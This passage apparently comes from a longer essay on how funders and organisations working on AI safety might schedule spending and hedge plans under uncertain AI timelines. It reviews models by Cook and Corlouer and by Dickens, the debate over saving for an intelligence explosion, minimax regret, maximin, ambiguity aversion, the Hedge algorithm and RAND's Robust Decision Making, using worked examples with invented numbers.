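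Many slow projects pass this test, including Ord's five-year book project, which has a one in five chance of coming too late. Starting it two years later would add the risk that AI arrives between the fifth and the seventh year. If the probability of arrival between year five and Ord's median of 2038 is spread evenly, the delay reduces the book's expected value by about 11%. A book can therefore be postponed two years to make time for an emergency plan, unless the delay also means losing the publisher or the public's interest.

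Work that grows by its own success is different, because starting late leaves it smaller from then on. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. He and MacAskill founded it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Taylor and MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism community grows by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, starting a movement two years late would leave it 17% to 36% smaller on any later date. The loss reaches the 20% threshold at a growth rate of about 12%, so a movement that would grow faster than that should start before the short project, and a slower one can wait. This assumes that growth depends on how long the movement has existed. If a surge of public interest in AI would bring in most of the members anyway, a late start would reduce membership less.

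Ord also lists founding a research field, completing a PhD, changing career and rising through a large organisation. Extra money later does little to speed up any of these. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. An option twice as good as the alternative still matches it in expected value if it has a 50% chance of coming too late.

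Economists have found that long lead times can also reverse the usual case for waiting. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, shows that uncertainty discourages investment when there is little delay between investing and earning. When the delay is long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment, and only greater uncertainty discourages it. A firm that waits for high prices before it starts building may not finish until prices have fallen. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports that, for plausible parameter values, firms with long lead times respond to uncertainty by starting slightly earlier and building a smaller plant.

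A small early start may also suit the foundation's team. Suppose a tenth of the team begins the slowest parts of the long project now, such as recruiting researchers, while the rest prepare for short timelines. The short project is then worth 72 instead of 80, and the long project loses 10% of its value to delay instead of 30%. The expected value is 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 90 = 86.4, compared with 80 for doing the long project first and 72 for doing the short project first with no early start on the long one. The mixed plan beats doing the long project first as long as the small start keeps the loss from delay below 18%.

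### A model of a funder's spending schedule

Money is easier to postpone than a career, and it earns interest until it is spent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model of how fast a funder should spend it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas.) The paper was published in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released.

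A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. Let *M* be the funder's money, *R* the stock of research and *I* the stock of influence. Let *x* be yearly spending on research and *y* yearly spending on influence. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks change at these rates:

*M*′ = *r* × *M* − *x* − *y*

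*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*

*I*′ = *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c*(*t*) − 0.25 × *I*

The interest rate *r* starts at 20%, roughly the rate at which the effective altruism community's money had been growing, and falls towards 8.5%. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research, and doubling spending on influence only 15% more new influence. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence halves in 2.8 years if nobody renews it. Existing influence makes further influence cheaper, but the factor *c*(*t*) falls as more people compete for the developers' attention, until influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

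The two stocks combine into preparedness, *S*, and the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment, *Q*, is an S-shaped function of it:

*S* = (*γ* × *R*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *γ* is the relative importance of research, *ρ* measures how well research can replace influence, and *l* and *S*₀ set the steepness and position of the curve. The funder does not know the arrival date, and so maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible dates:

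*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *e*^(−*d* × *t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the funder's timelines. The discount rate *d*, here 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. A computer then searches for the best schedule. The logic resembles the equal-marginal rule for dividing a budget: while the funder is both spending and saving, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved should all add the same amount to *U*.

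The table shows the share of capital that the funder should have spent each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and the success curve is flatter in the harder cases.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
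| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was then spending at most 3% a year, which was too low in every case they modelled. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised *U* by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% with hard difficulty and a 2050 median.

The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because success follows an S-curve as preparedness increases. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. It has to spend quickly to reach the steep part if it has eight years left, but it can let its money grow first if it has 28.

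### Warnings, wagers and robustness

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period in which everybody knows that AGI is about to arrive and the funder can spend some of its savings at the last minute. Compared with no warning, a six-month warning in which the funder spends 10% of its money raised *U* by 36%, and a one-year warning in which it spends 20% raised *U* by 56%. In the model, the prospect of a warning raised the best rate of spending beforehand, although one might expect it to favour saving.

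These two gains are less reliable than the main results, which assume no warning. In the model, last-minute money has much lower exponents than ordinary spending (0.05 instead of 0.3 for research), and there is no constant to convert between the two. Counting the money in dollars instead of millions of dollars would therefore change how useful a late dollar looks relative to an early one. This problem doesn't affect the general point that a warning is useful only if somebody is ready to act on it.

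The paper also tests a "wager" on long timelines, a version of playing to your outs in which a funder who expects AGI soon saves its money in case AGI arrives late. In the model this is seldom worthwhile. The chance of success must be low now but able to rise steeply over the next few decades, the discount rate must be low, and influence must be either unimportant or slow to become more expensive. In the case where the wager was worthwhile, the chance of success in 2022 was only 0.1%. The opposite wager, spending fast despite a median AGI forecast of 2050, can make sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence quickly fades or becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this wager deserved more study because the chance to make it would soon be gone.

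In November 2022 Cook added a check that drew nearly all the parameters at random from wide ranges instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. The check used few samples, but it suggests that a funder unsure of nearly all the parameters should have spent somewhat more than the community did, but far less than 35%.

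Cook described thinking for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer, about each of the model's roughly 40 parameters. Cook and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research funded by others. The funder also cannot delay AGI, returns to spending stay the same throughout, and the computer does not always find the best schedule. The model includes little of the option value that Arrow and Fisher described, because the funder finds out whether AGI has arrived, and perhaps hears an alarm, but never learns midway that research is harder than it thought or that its timelines were wrong.

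Two of the inputs soon went out of date. The starting sum of $4 billion was a share of the community's estimated wealth of $32.3 billion, and $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Halving the starting money cut *U* by 31% in the model. A funder with much less money should also spend a smaller share of it at first and save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Timelines, however, have changed in a way that favors spending sooner. A 2030 median was eight years away in 2022. Eight years from now is about 2034, and several forecasters now expect AI much sooner than that. The 3% figure also describes spending in 2022, not current spending.

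### What a better forecast is worth

If the best schedule depends so heavily on timelines, a funder might pay for better forecasts before spending on anything else. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the model to estimate how much such forecasts would help. The funder is unsure whether to trust a short forecast (median 2027) or a medium one (median 2039). When the funder's beliefs change, Cook measured the gain from switching from the schedule that suited the old beliefs to the one that suits the new beliefs, judging both schedules by the new beliefs.

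Shifting the funder's trust in either forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain. Moving from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other raised *U* by 20% to 40%, and the gains were greatest when success was hard. Cook's post is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. The summary gives 40% for a funder wrongly confident in medium timelines and 20% for one wrongly confident in short timelines, but according to the list of findings, people very confident in short timelines have more to gain.

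Small errors do little harm because, near the best plan, the last dollar does almost as much good wherever it goes. Suppose the foundation divides its money between two scenarios with logarithmic returns and equal stakes, and each really has a 50% chance. If it believes the odds are 60 to 40 and splits its money accordingly, it does as much good as it would with the right split and 2% less money. If it believes 95 to 5, the mistake is like losing 56% of the budget. The second error in the odds is four and a half times as large as the first, but it reduces the good done by about forty times as much.

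Refining a forecast from 50% to 55% is therefore rarely worth much of a funder's time, but checking whether a confident forecast has a serious flaw may be worth a lot. The value of forecasting also depends on how easily plans can change. If the foundation's team can postpone its long project without loss, doing the short project first achieves 96, and even a perfect forecast would add nothing. If postponing means a 30% loss and the team cannot make a small early start, its best plan achieves 80, and a perfect forecast would add 16. With the small start, the forecast would add 9.6. A funder that cannot get better forecasts can get some of the same benefit by making its plans easier to change.

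### Does money still matter after AI arrives?

Other models give different results from Cook and Corlouer's, often because of a different assumption about whether unspent money will still be useful once AI arrives. Michael Dickens's earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, assumes that a funder needs to pay for some unknown amount of safety research before AGI arrives. If it pays for enough, humanity survives and the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade.

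These rates are low largely because leftover money keeps its value. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and its best plan spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions everything. In reply to a reader, Dickens tried the model on labour instead of money. If work on building the community returns 20% a year and the median arrival date is 2050, everybody should build the community until 2050 and only then turn to research. Under that plan, no research would be done before an early arrival, so it would be a bet on long timelines for anyone who thinks early arrival likely.

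Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes the opposite, that money will not matter after the singularity (the point at which AI transforms the world). A donor who knew the date would give an equal amount each year until then. If five years and ten years are equally likely, the donor should spread half the money over each period, giving 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for another five. With a full probability distribution and a median of seven years, the donor gives around 20% in the first year and less each year after that. Dickens advises recalculating before every donation, because each year without a singularity is evidence about the date.

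This model leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought funds that bet on AI might return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens assumes about 5% after inflation and replied that a few exceptional years are no reason to expect more. Money growing at 5% a year takes about 14 years to double, while at 50% it grows tenfold in less than six. The higher rate would be a strong reason to wait if the donor could count on it and still had time to spend the money.

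Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for waiting in Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times. They also reject AGI as a deadline for spending. They think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, because AI workers could then do the jobs that organisations struggle to fill today. They think the argument for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

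The funding platform Manifund replied in August. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* says that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30% to 50%, which is roughly 9% to 15% a year and within Cook and Corlouer's range. Its main objection is that future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will rise too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the field's philanthropic funding. If all the money grows tenfold, the same donor's $10 billion might be 1% of what others give in a year.

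The strength of MacAskill's case for waiting depends on how quickly returns to spending diminish across the whole field. If returns are logarithmic, growth in all donors' funds cancels out and does not favour waiting, while an influx of new donors favours giving now. The LessWrong post *we need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges donors who can act fast to start neglected projects before it does. But if AI labour greatly increases the number of good projects, returns will fall more slowly and MacAskill's case will be stronger.

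Both sides recognise that some things take time however much money is available. Manifund argues that organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust, and that funders need practice before they can give away large sums well. MacAskill worries that the case for saving might fail if philanthropy can grow only through step-by-step learning in the real world, which no amount of AI thinking can speed up. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying that the best use of money now may often be whatever allows a donor to give more, and more effectively, during the explosion.

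Suppose the foundation saves $80 million, which doubles by the time the money is needed (these numbers are invented too). Without experienced grantees, each dollar does only 60% of the good it could, so the $160 million does as much good as $96 million would with them. If the foundation spends $5 million now on building organisations and that raises the figure to 80%, it will later have $150 million that does as much good as $120 million would. The $5 million has to be spent now, but most of the rest can wait.

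## Regret: rules that hedge without relying on probabilities

All the rules so far have needed a probability for each scenario. A funder that does not trust its probabilities, or whose board cannot agree on them, can instead compare how far each plan would fall short in each scenario. Regret is the gap between what a plan yields in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would have yielded. If V(*x*, *s*) is again the good that plan *x* does in scenario *s*, its regret is

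R(*x*, *s*) = max V(*y*, *s*) − V(*x*, *s*),

where the maximum is over all the available plans *y*. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage also argues briefly against acting on a best estimate alone. If people treated their best estimates as true, few would buy life insurance for next year, because few expect to die so soon.

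### Two thirds for a one-in-ten chance

Suppose a funder puts a share *x* of its effort into short timelines and the rest into long ones. The effort is worth 100*x* if AI arrives early and 50(1 − *x*) if it arrives late (all the numbers for this funder are invented). The best plan for early arrival yields 100, so the regret in that case is 100(1 − *x*). The best plan for late arrival yields 50, so the regret there is 50*x*. Raising *x* reduces one regret and increases the other, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

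100(1 − *x*) = 50*x*, so *x* = 2/3.

The funder then has a regret of about 33 whichever scenario happens. The calculation uses no probabilities, so the answer is two thirds whether early arrival has a 10% or a 60% chance.

If the funder puts the chance at 10%, the expected value is 10*x* + 45(1 − *x*), or 45 − 35*x*. A funder that maximises expected value sets *x* to zero and expects 45. Minimax regret produces a hedge so large that the expected value falls to less than 22.

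Diminishing returns don't bring the two rules much closer together. If the payoffs are 100√*x* and 50√(1 − *x*), maximising expected value puts about 5% of the effort into short timelines, while minimax regret puts 64% there.

### Maximin

Maximin chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best. In the linear example, this happens when 100*x* = 50(1 − *x*), so *x* is one third and the funder achieves 33 in either scenario. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases. One such case is when the best plan for each scenario achieves the same amount. If the best plan for late arrival also achieved 100, both rules would set *x* at one half.

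Savage thought maximin untenable because it can make evidence useless. He imagined someone whose ladder may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit, while using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin, the owner should buy a new ladder, which limits the loss to 1, however well the old one does in tests. Suppose a free test is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who follows the test loses 1.45 units on average, more than the cost of a new ladder, so under maximin the owner should ignore the test. Under minimax regret, the owner should use it, because following the test never has an expected regret above 0.45, while buying a new ladder without testing has a regret of 2 if the old one was sound. A funder that intends to learn from forecasts has the same reason to avoid maximin.

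Maximin can also base the choice of plan entirely on a disaster in which every plan does badly. Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe such a case in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Maximin picks whichever plan is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if it does much worse in every other scenario. Minimax regret gives the disaster little weight, because the choice of plan hardly affects the outcome there.

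### A cap on regret

A funder can limit its regret while still using its probabilities. *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposed ruling out every option whose worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case loss by more than a set amount, then choosing the remaining option that does best on average under a guessed probability distribution. Statisticians still use the method. For example, *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) applies it to make estimates less sensitive to the initial distribution.

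Suppose the funder maximises expected value but allows a regret of at most 90. Regret under early arrival is 100(1 − *x*), so *x* must be at least 10%. Expected value falls as *x* rises, so the funder chooses exactly 10%, which lowers expected value from 45 to 41.5.

| Rule | Share for short timelines | Yield if early | Yield if late | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0% | 0 | 50 | 45 | 100 |
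| Expected value, regret at most 90 | 10% | 10 | 45 | 41.5 | 90 |
| Maximin | 33% | 33 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Minimax regret | 67% | 67 | 17 | 22 | 33 |

Lowering the cap by another 10 units moves another tenth of the effort to short timelines and reduces expected value by another 3.5 units. At a cap of 100 there is no hedge, and at 33 the rule becomes minimax regret. With square-root returns, a cap of 90 changes nothing, because the funder already spends 5% on short timelines, which brings its largest regret down to 78.

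The hedge is small only because somebody set the cap on regret at 90, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that number. Staff who already want to spend 10% can choose the cap that produces that figure, so the cap needs a justification that doesn't depend on the size of the resulting hedge. In this example, a regret of at most 90 means achieving at least 10 if AI arrives early. If the smallest useful emergency team would take a tenth of the funder's effort, the funder has a reason to choose 90 instead of 95. The board can also judge the cap by asking whether this protection is worth giving up 8% of expected value.

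The people who would bear the loss should have a say in the cap on regret. A foundation's board can set one for its own grants. An AI company's board is less well placed to do so, because much of the harm from being unprepared would fall on outsiders, so the board may tolerate too much regret. For a government, the legislature is the natural body to set the cap, and it can do so before officials calculate which programmes the cap would favour.

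### A board that cannot agree

Savage adapted minimax regret for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. For each plan, each member calculates how much expected value would be lost compared with the plan that member thinks best. The group then chooses the plan whose largest loss is smallest.

Suppose one board member gives early arrival a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. The first member expects a share *x* for short timelines to lose 35*x* units, and the second expects it to lose 40(1 − *x*). These losses are equal when *x* is about 53%, where each member expects the plan to lose about 19 units.

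Savage himself called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. If nine members said 10% and one said 60%, the answer would still be 53%. Members also have a reason to exaggerate, because the second member could raise the share to 71% by claiming to believe 90%.

A board can do better by agreeing on evidence in advance. In Savage's example, Peter and Paul have to make a joint bet on how a large electorate has voted. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. They can examine 1,001 ballots first, so they agree to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each thinks the sample has only about a 0.08% chance of misleading them, so both are happy with the plan without having changed their minds. Board members who disagree about timelines could likewise agree now on which results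 by the end of 2027 would lead them to reallocate the money. Savage warned that whoever loses will probably feel cheated by an unlikely accident and want to break the agreement, so the board should put it in writing.

### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike acting on probabilities they do not know. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B explains this, because anyone who thought black less likely than red in urn B should prefer betting on red there to betting on urn A.

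Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the lowest expected value that any of them gives. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if following this rule. Under one of these axioms, which expresses a taste for hedging, a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either. With urn B, for example, tossing a coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

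A simple rule of this kind gives weight *e* to the worst case and 1 − *e* to expected value. In the funder's example, it maximises

*e* × min(100*x*, 50(1 − *x*)) + (1 − *e*) × (45 − 35*x*).

When *x* is below one third, early arrival is the worst case, so raising *x* gains at a rate of 100*e* and loses at a rate of 35(1 − *e*). The loss is greater when *e* is below 35/135, or about 26%, so the funder should not hedge at all. Above that threshold, the best *x* jumps to one third, the maximin answer, and stays there however large *e* becomes. Ambiguity aversion therefore never leads this funder to choose a 10% hedge.

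Giving weight *e* to the worst case is equivalent to judging each plan by the least favourable probability of early arrival between 0.1(1 − *e*) and 0.1 + 0.9*e*. When *e* is 26%, the top of this range is one third, the probability at which effort does equal expected good in either scenario. A funder that is sure the probability lies between 5% and 20% should not hedge in this example, however much it dislikes ambiguity. But a funder might think that either Ord's rough 10% for early arrival or the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% could be right. That range includes one third, so the funder has reason to hedge if it is averse to ambiguity.

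Linear returns cause the sudden jump. If returns follow a square root instead, the share for short timelines rises smoothly from 5% to 20% as *e* goes from zero to 11%, and then stays at 20%.

### When the probabilities are good

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, even when they are well founded. The funder in the example would put two thirds of its effort into early arrival even if the chance of it were one in a million. Savage gave the example of an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that car engines would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anybody would gladly have bet against obsolescence.

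The rule's recommendation also depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which AI arrives next month and short-timelines work is worth 300*x*. The regret in that scenario is 300(1 − *x*), and the recommended share rises from 67% to 86%, however implausible the scenario is. Anderson and Zachary show that this dependence is general. If a plan consists of *n* quantities that the planner can vary continuously, then under fairly mild conditions at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the recommendation. If the plan is a single number, such as how much electricity capacity to buy, at most two scenarios determine it, however many are listed. A planner who uses the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of extreme scenarios.

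Anderson and Zachary also explain why public bodies like the rule. Planning decisions can be worth a lot to particular firms, and a fixed procedure without subjective probabilities protects officials from accusations of favouritism. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) argues instead that officials should justify their decisions scientifically rather than deliberately avoid probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise for planners who cannot give exact probabilities but can rank some of them. Such a planner could specify that each extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it resembles, and then minimise the largest expected regret consistent with that ranking.

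Savage defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb. He thought it reasonable when the largest regret it allows is quite small compared with what other serious options risk in scenarios that are not far-fetched. Someone who urges a different plan, perhaps because of a good tip, then cannot promise as small a loss. In the funder's example, the rule allows a regret of 33, while ignoring short timelines risks a regret of 100. A third is not very small, so Savage's test supports the rule only weakly here. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the revised edition, Savage had lost faith in the rule and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

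### An option that nobody would choose

Another long-standing objection, from the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose an applicant offers the funder a reckless programme that would take all the funder's effort. It yields 110 if AI arrives late but does 2,000 units of harm if AI arrives early. At a 10% chance of early arrival, its expected value is −101, and minimax regret rejects it too. But the best available result for late arrival is now 110 instead of 50, so the regret in that scenario rises to 60 + 50*x*. Setting this equal to 100(1 − *x*) gives a share of 27% for short timelines, down from 67% before the programme was offered.

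Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher also has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, considers such arguments convincing grounds for rejecting minimax regret. The rule's dependence on the other options also leaves it open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a project is the single best choice in at least one scenario, somebody can make it win by adding a suitable decoy. An applicant who understood the rule might therefore submit two proposals, one only to improve the other's chances. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one makes manipulation harder, because one extreme proposal hardly changes the median.

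Defenders reply that the weakness is limited. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding an option that is worse than another in every scenario cannot change the advice. The reckless programme changes the advice only because it would be the best choice if AI arrived late. The funder can also exclude proposals that risk intolerable harm before calculating regrets, and check that applicants' promised results are realistic.

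Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), goes further and argues that breaking this axiom is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that obeying such axioms is not in itself a good test of a decision rule. Manski considers it more important that minimax regret need never lead to a plan that another plan at least matches in every scenario and beats in at least one. Savage replied that the behaviour looks less strange in a group. For example, a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck when it learns that goose is available.

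Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. They prove that if adding options never changes how such a rule chooses among the existing ones, the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A funder that chooses by regret must therefore either accept that a new option can change its choice among the old ones or use probabilities.

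### The Hedge algorithm

Regret is more useful when a decision repeats and each round brings feedback. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, imagine a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets several friends bet for him. He wants to divide his money among them so that, over the season, he does nearly as well as if he had staked everything with the luckiest one. A funder that listens to several forecasters can use Freund and Schapire's method, called Hedge, to do nearly as well as if it had followed only the best forecaster.

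The funder gives each forecaster a weight, which can be equal at first or reflect prior trust. After each round it scores forecaster *i* with a loss *ℓ*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new weight = old weight × *e*^(−*η* × *ℓ*ᵢ).

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, and *η* sets how quickly the funder reacts. The funder then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Because the multiplier is always above zero, no forecaster's weight reaches zero, and one who was wrong for years can recover.

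Regret now means the funder's total loss, averaged over the forecasters by weight each round, minus the total loss of the best single forecaster. With *N* forecasters, equal starting weights and *T* rounds, it is at most

(ln *N*)/*η* + *η* × *T*/8.

The proof follows the sum of the weights before rescaling. If the funder's loss in a round is *ℓ*, that round multiplies the sum by at most *e*^(−*η* × *ℓ* + *η*²/8), so large losses for the funder make the sum small. But the sum can never be smaller than the best forecaster's own weight, which after a total loss of *L* is *e*^(−*η* × *L*)/*N*. The funder's total loss therefore cannot exceed *L* by more than the bound. Setting *η* to √(8 ln *N*/*T*) makes the bound as small as possible, and it becomes

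√((*T*/2) × ln *N*).

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states this limit, which is less than half the one in Freund and Schapire's 1995 paper. The lower limit holds even if an opponent who knows the funder's weights chooses the losses. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no other algorithm can achieve a better worst-case rate of growth.

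Suppose a funder follows four forecasters for ten years and scores them once a year. The best *η* is about 1.05. If their losses in the first year are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the best forecaster's weight rises from 25% to about 35% and the worst forecaster's falls to about 15%. Total regret over the decade is at most 2.6, or 0.26 a year. Over 100 rounds the limit is 8.3, or 0.083 a round.

For a single round, Hedge's limit on regret is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.75 guaranteed by giving the four forecasters equal weight. The arrival of transformative AI is a single round, and by the time the funder learns which forecaster had the date right, there may be no later round in which to use that knowledge. The guarantee also assumes that the loss in each round is at most 1, and it measures regret only against the best forecaster on the funder's list. If all four expect AI after 2045 and it arrives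 in 2028, the funder could have no regret in this sense and still be completely unprepared.

Intermediate forecasts do give repeated feedback. Each year the forecasters could predict benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, which METR estimated in November. The funder would score the predictions, update each forecaster's weight, use the weights to combine their probabilities for the arrival date, and divide the next year's grants accordingly. Hedge does not guarantee that whoever predicts next year's benchmarks best also knows most about 2040, so the funder should be cautious about how much the scores change its long-term funding.

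The funder also does not know *T*, since the rounds may end when AI arrives. The original algorithm needs *T* in advance to set *η*, but *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) describes a version where *η* falls as the rounds go by. That version's limit on regret is roughly twice as high but holds no matter when the rounds end.

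## Robust decision making: plans that do acceptably in most futures

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it needs a list of scenarios and an agreed score for every plan in each one. A board discussing AI may have neither. Its members may disagree about how likely an early arrival is, whether emergency plans would work, and how much delay a safer outcome is worth. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model that links actions to results, or the values used to judge the results.

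Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of uncertainty. At the mildest level, statistical uncertainty, probabilities describe the situation well. At the next level, people can list what might happen but cannot say how likely any of it is. Further along, they understand too little to write sensible scenarios, and at the most severe level they do not know what they are missing. Next year's benchmark scores probably belong near the mild end, and the effect of today's grants on the world of 2050 near the severe end. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI regulators face deep uncertainty because nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. By the time regulators understand a system's effects, it may be too late to intervene.

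### How the method works

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making for such cases. It grew out of arguments at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight. Lempert (2025) likewise writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims for better decisions rather than better predictions.

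An analysis has five steps:

1. The people involved state their goals, their options and the uncertainties that could affect the results. Analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They use a search algorithm to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option meets its goals from those in which it fails.
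4. Everyone compares the trade-offs, such as how much an option gives up in one group of futures to do better in another.
5. They revise the weak options, add new ones and test again.

In Robust Decision Making, participants start with the options and work out what they would have to believe to prefer one of them, whereas in a conventional analysis they first settle the probabilities and then calculate the best option. Two board members who will never agree on when transformative AI will arrive may still agree on a plan if they find that it fails only in futures they both consider very unlikely.

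The usual rule for the final choice is robust satisficing, which means picking the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures. The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" to describe accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

Lempert's standard example is a study he and Robalino published in 2000. They asked whether a government that taxes carbon to cut greenhouse gas emissions should also subsidise clean technology. In standard economic models, a tax is enough. But subsidies might help if firms hesitate to adopt unfamiliar technology, or if the technology becomes much cheaper as more firms use it.

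Robalino and Lempert built a model with 30 uncertain inputs, in which firms choose among energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and energy use between 1950 and 2000, and had a computer pick 1,611 that differed from one another as much as possible. Projected emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these combinations.

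The tax alone and the combination of tax and subsidy consistently did better than the subsidy alone or no policy. Five inputs mattered most. Four described obstacles to the spread of technology, and one described the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were small, and the combination did best otherwise. Leaving the subsidy out when the combination was better did much more harm than adding it when the tax alone was better. A computer search of the other inputs found no futures that would overturn this conclusion.

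The subsidy therefore hedged against the possibility that the standard view of technology was wrong. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, the study also showed that the combination was preferable if both serious obstacles and high damage were at least moderately likely. A government could use that result without settling on exact probabilities.

### Three AI safety portfolios

Suppose the foundation with $100 million scores three portfolios in each of four futures (all the scores are invented). The main plan puts everything into work with American companies and officials, which will produce results in the 2030s. The field-building plan trains researchers and founds institutions in several countries. The hedged plan follows the main plan but moves $10 million to a standing emergency team and $5 million to contacts with Chinese researchers. The board decides that a score of 50 is good enough.

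| Portfolio | AI before 2029 | 2029–2045, US leads | 2029–2045, China leads | AI after 2045 | Futures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main plan | 10 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Field-building | 5 | 40 | 55 | 90 | 2 |
| Main plan with hedges | 55 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 3 |

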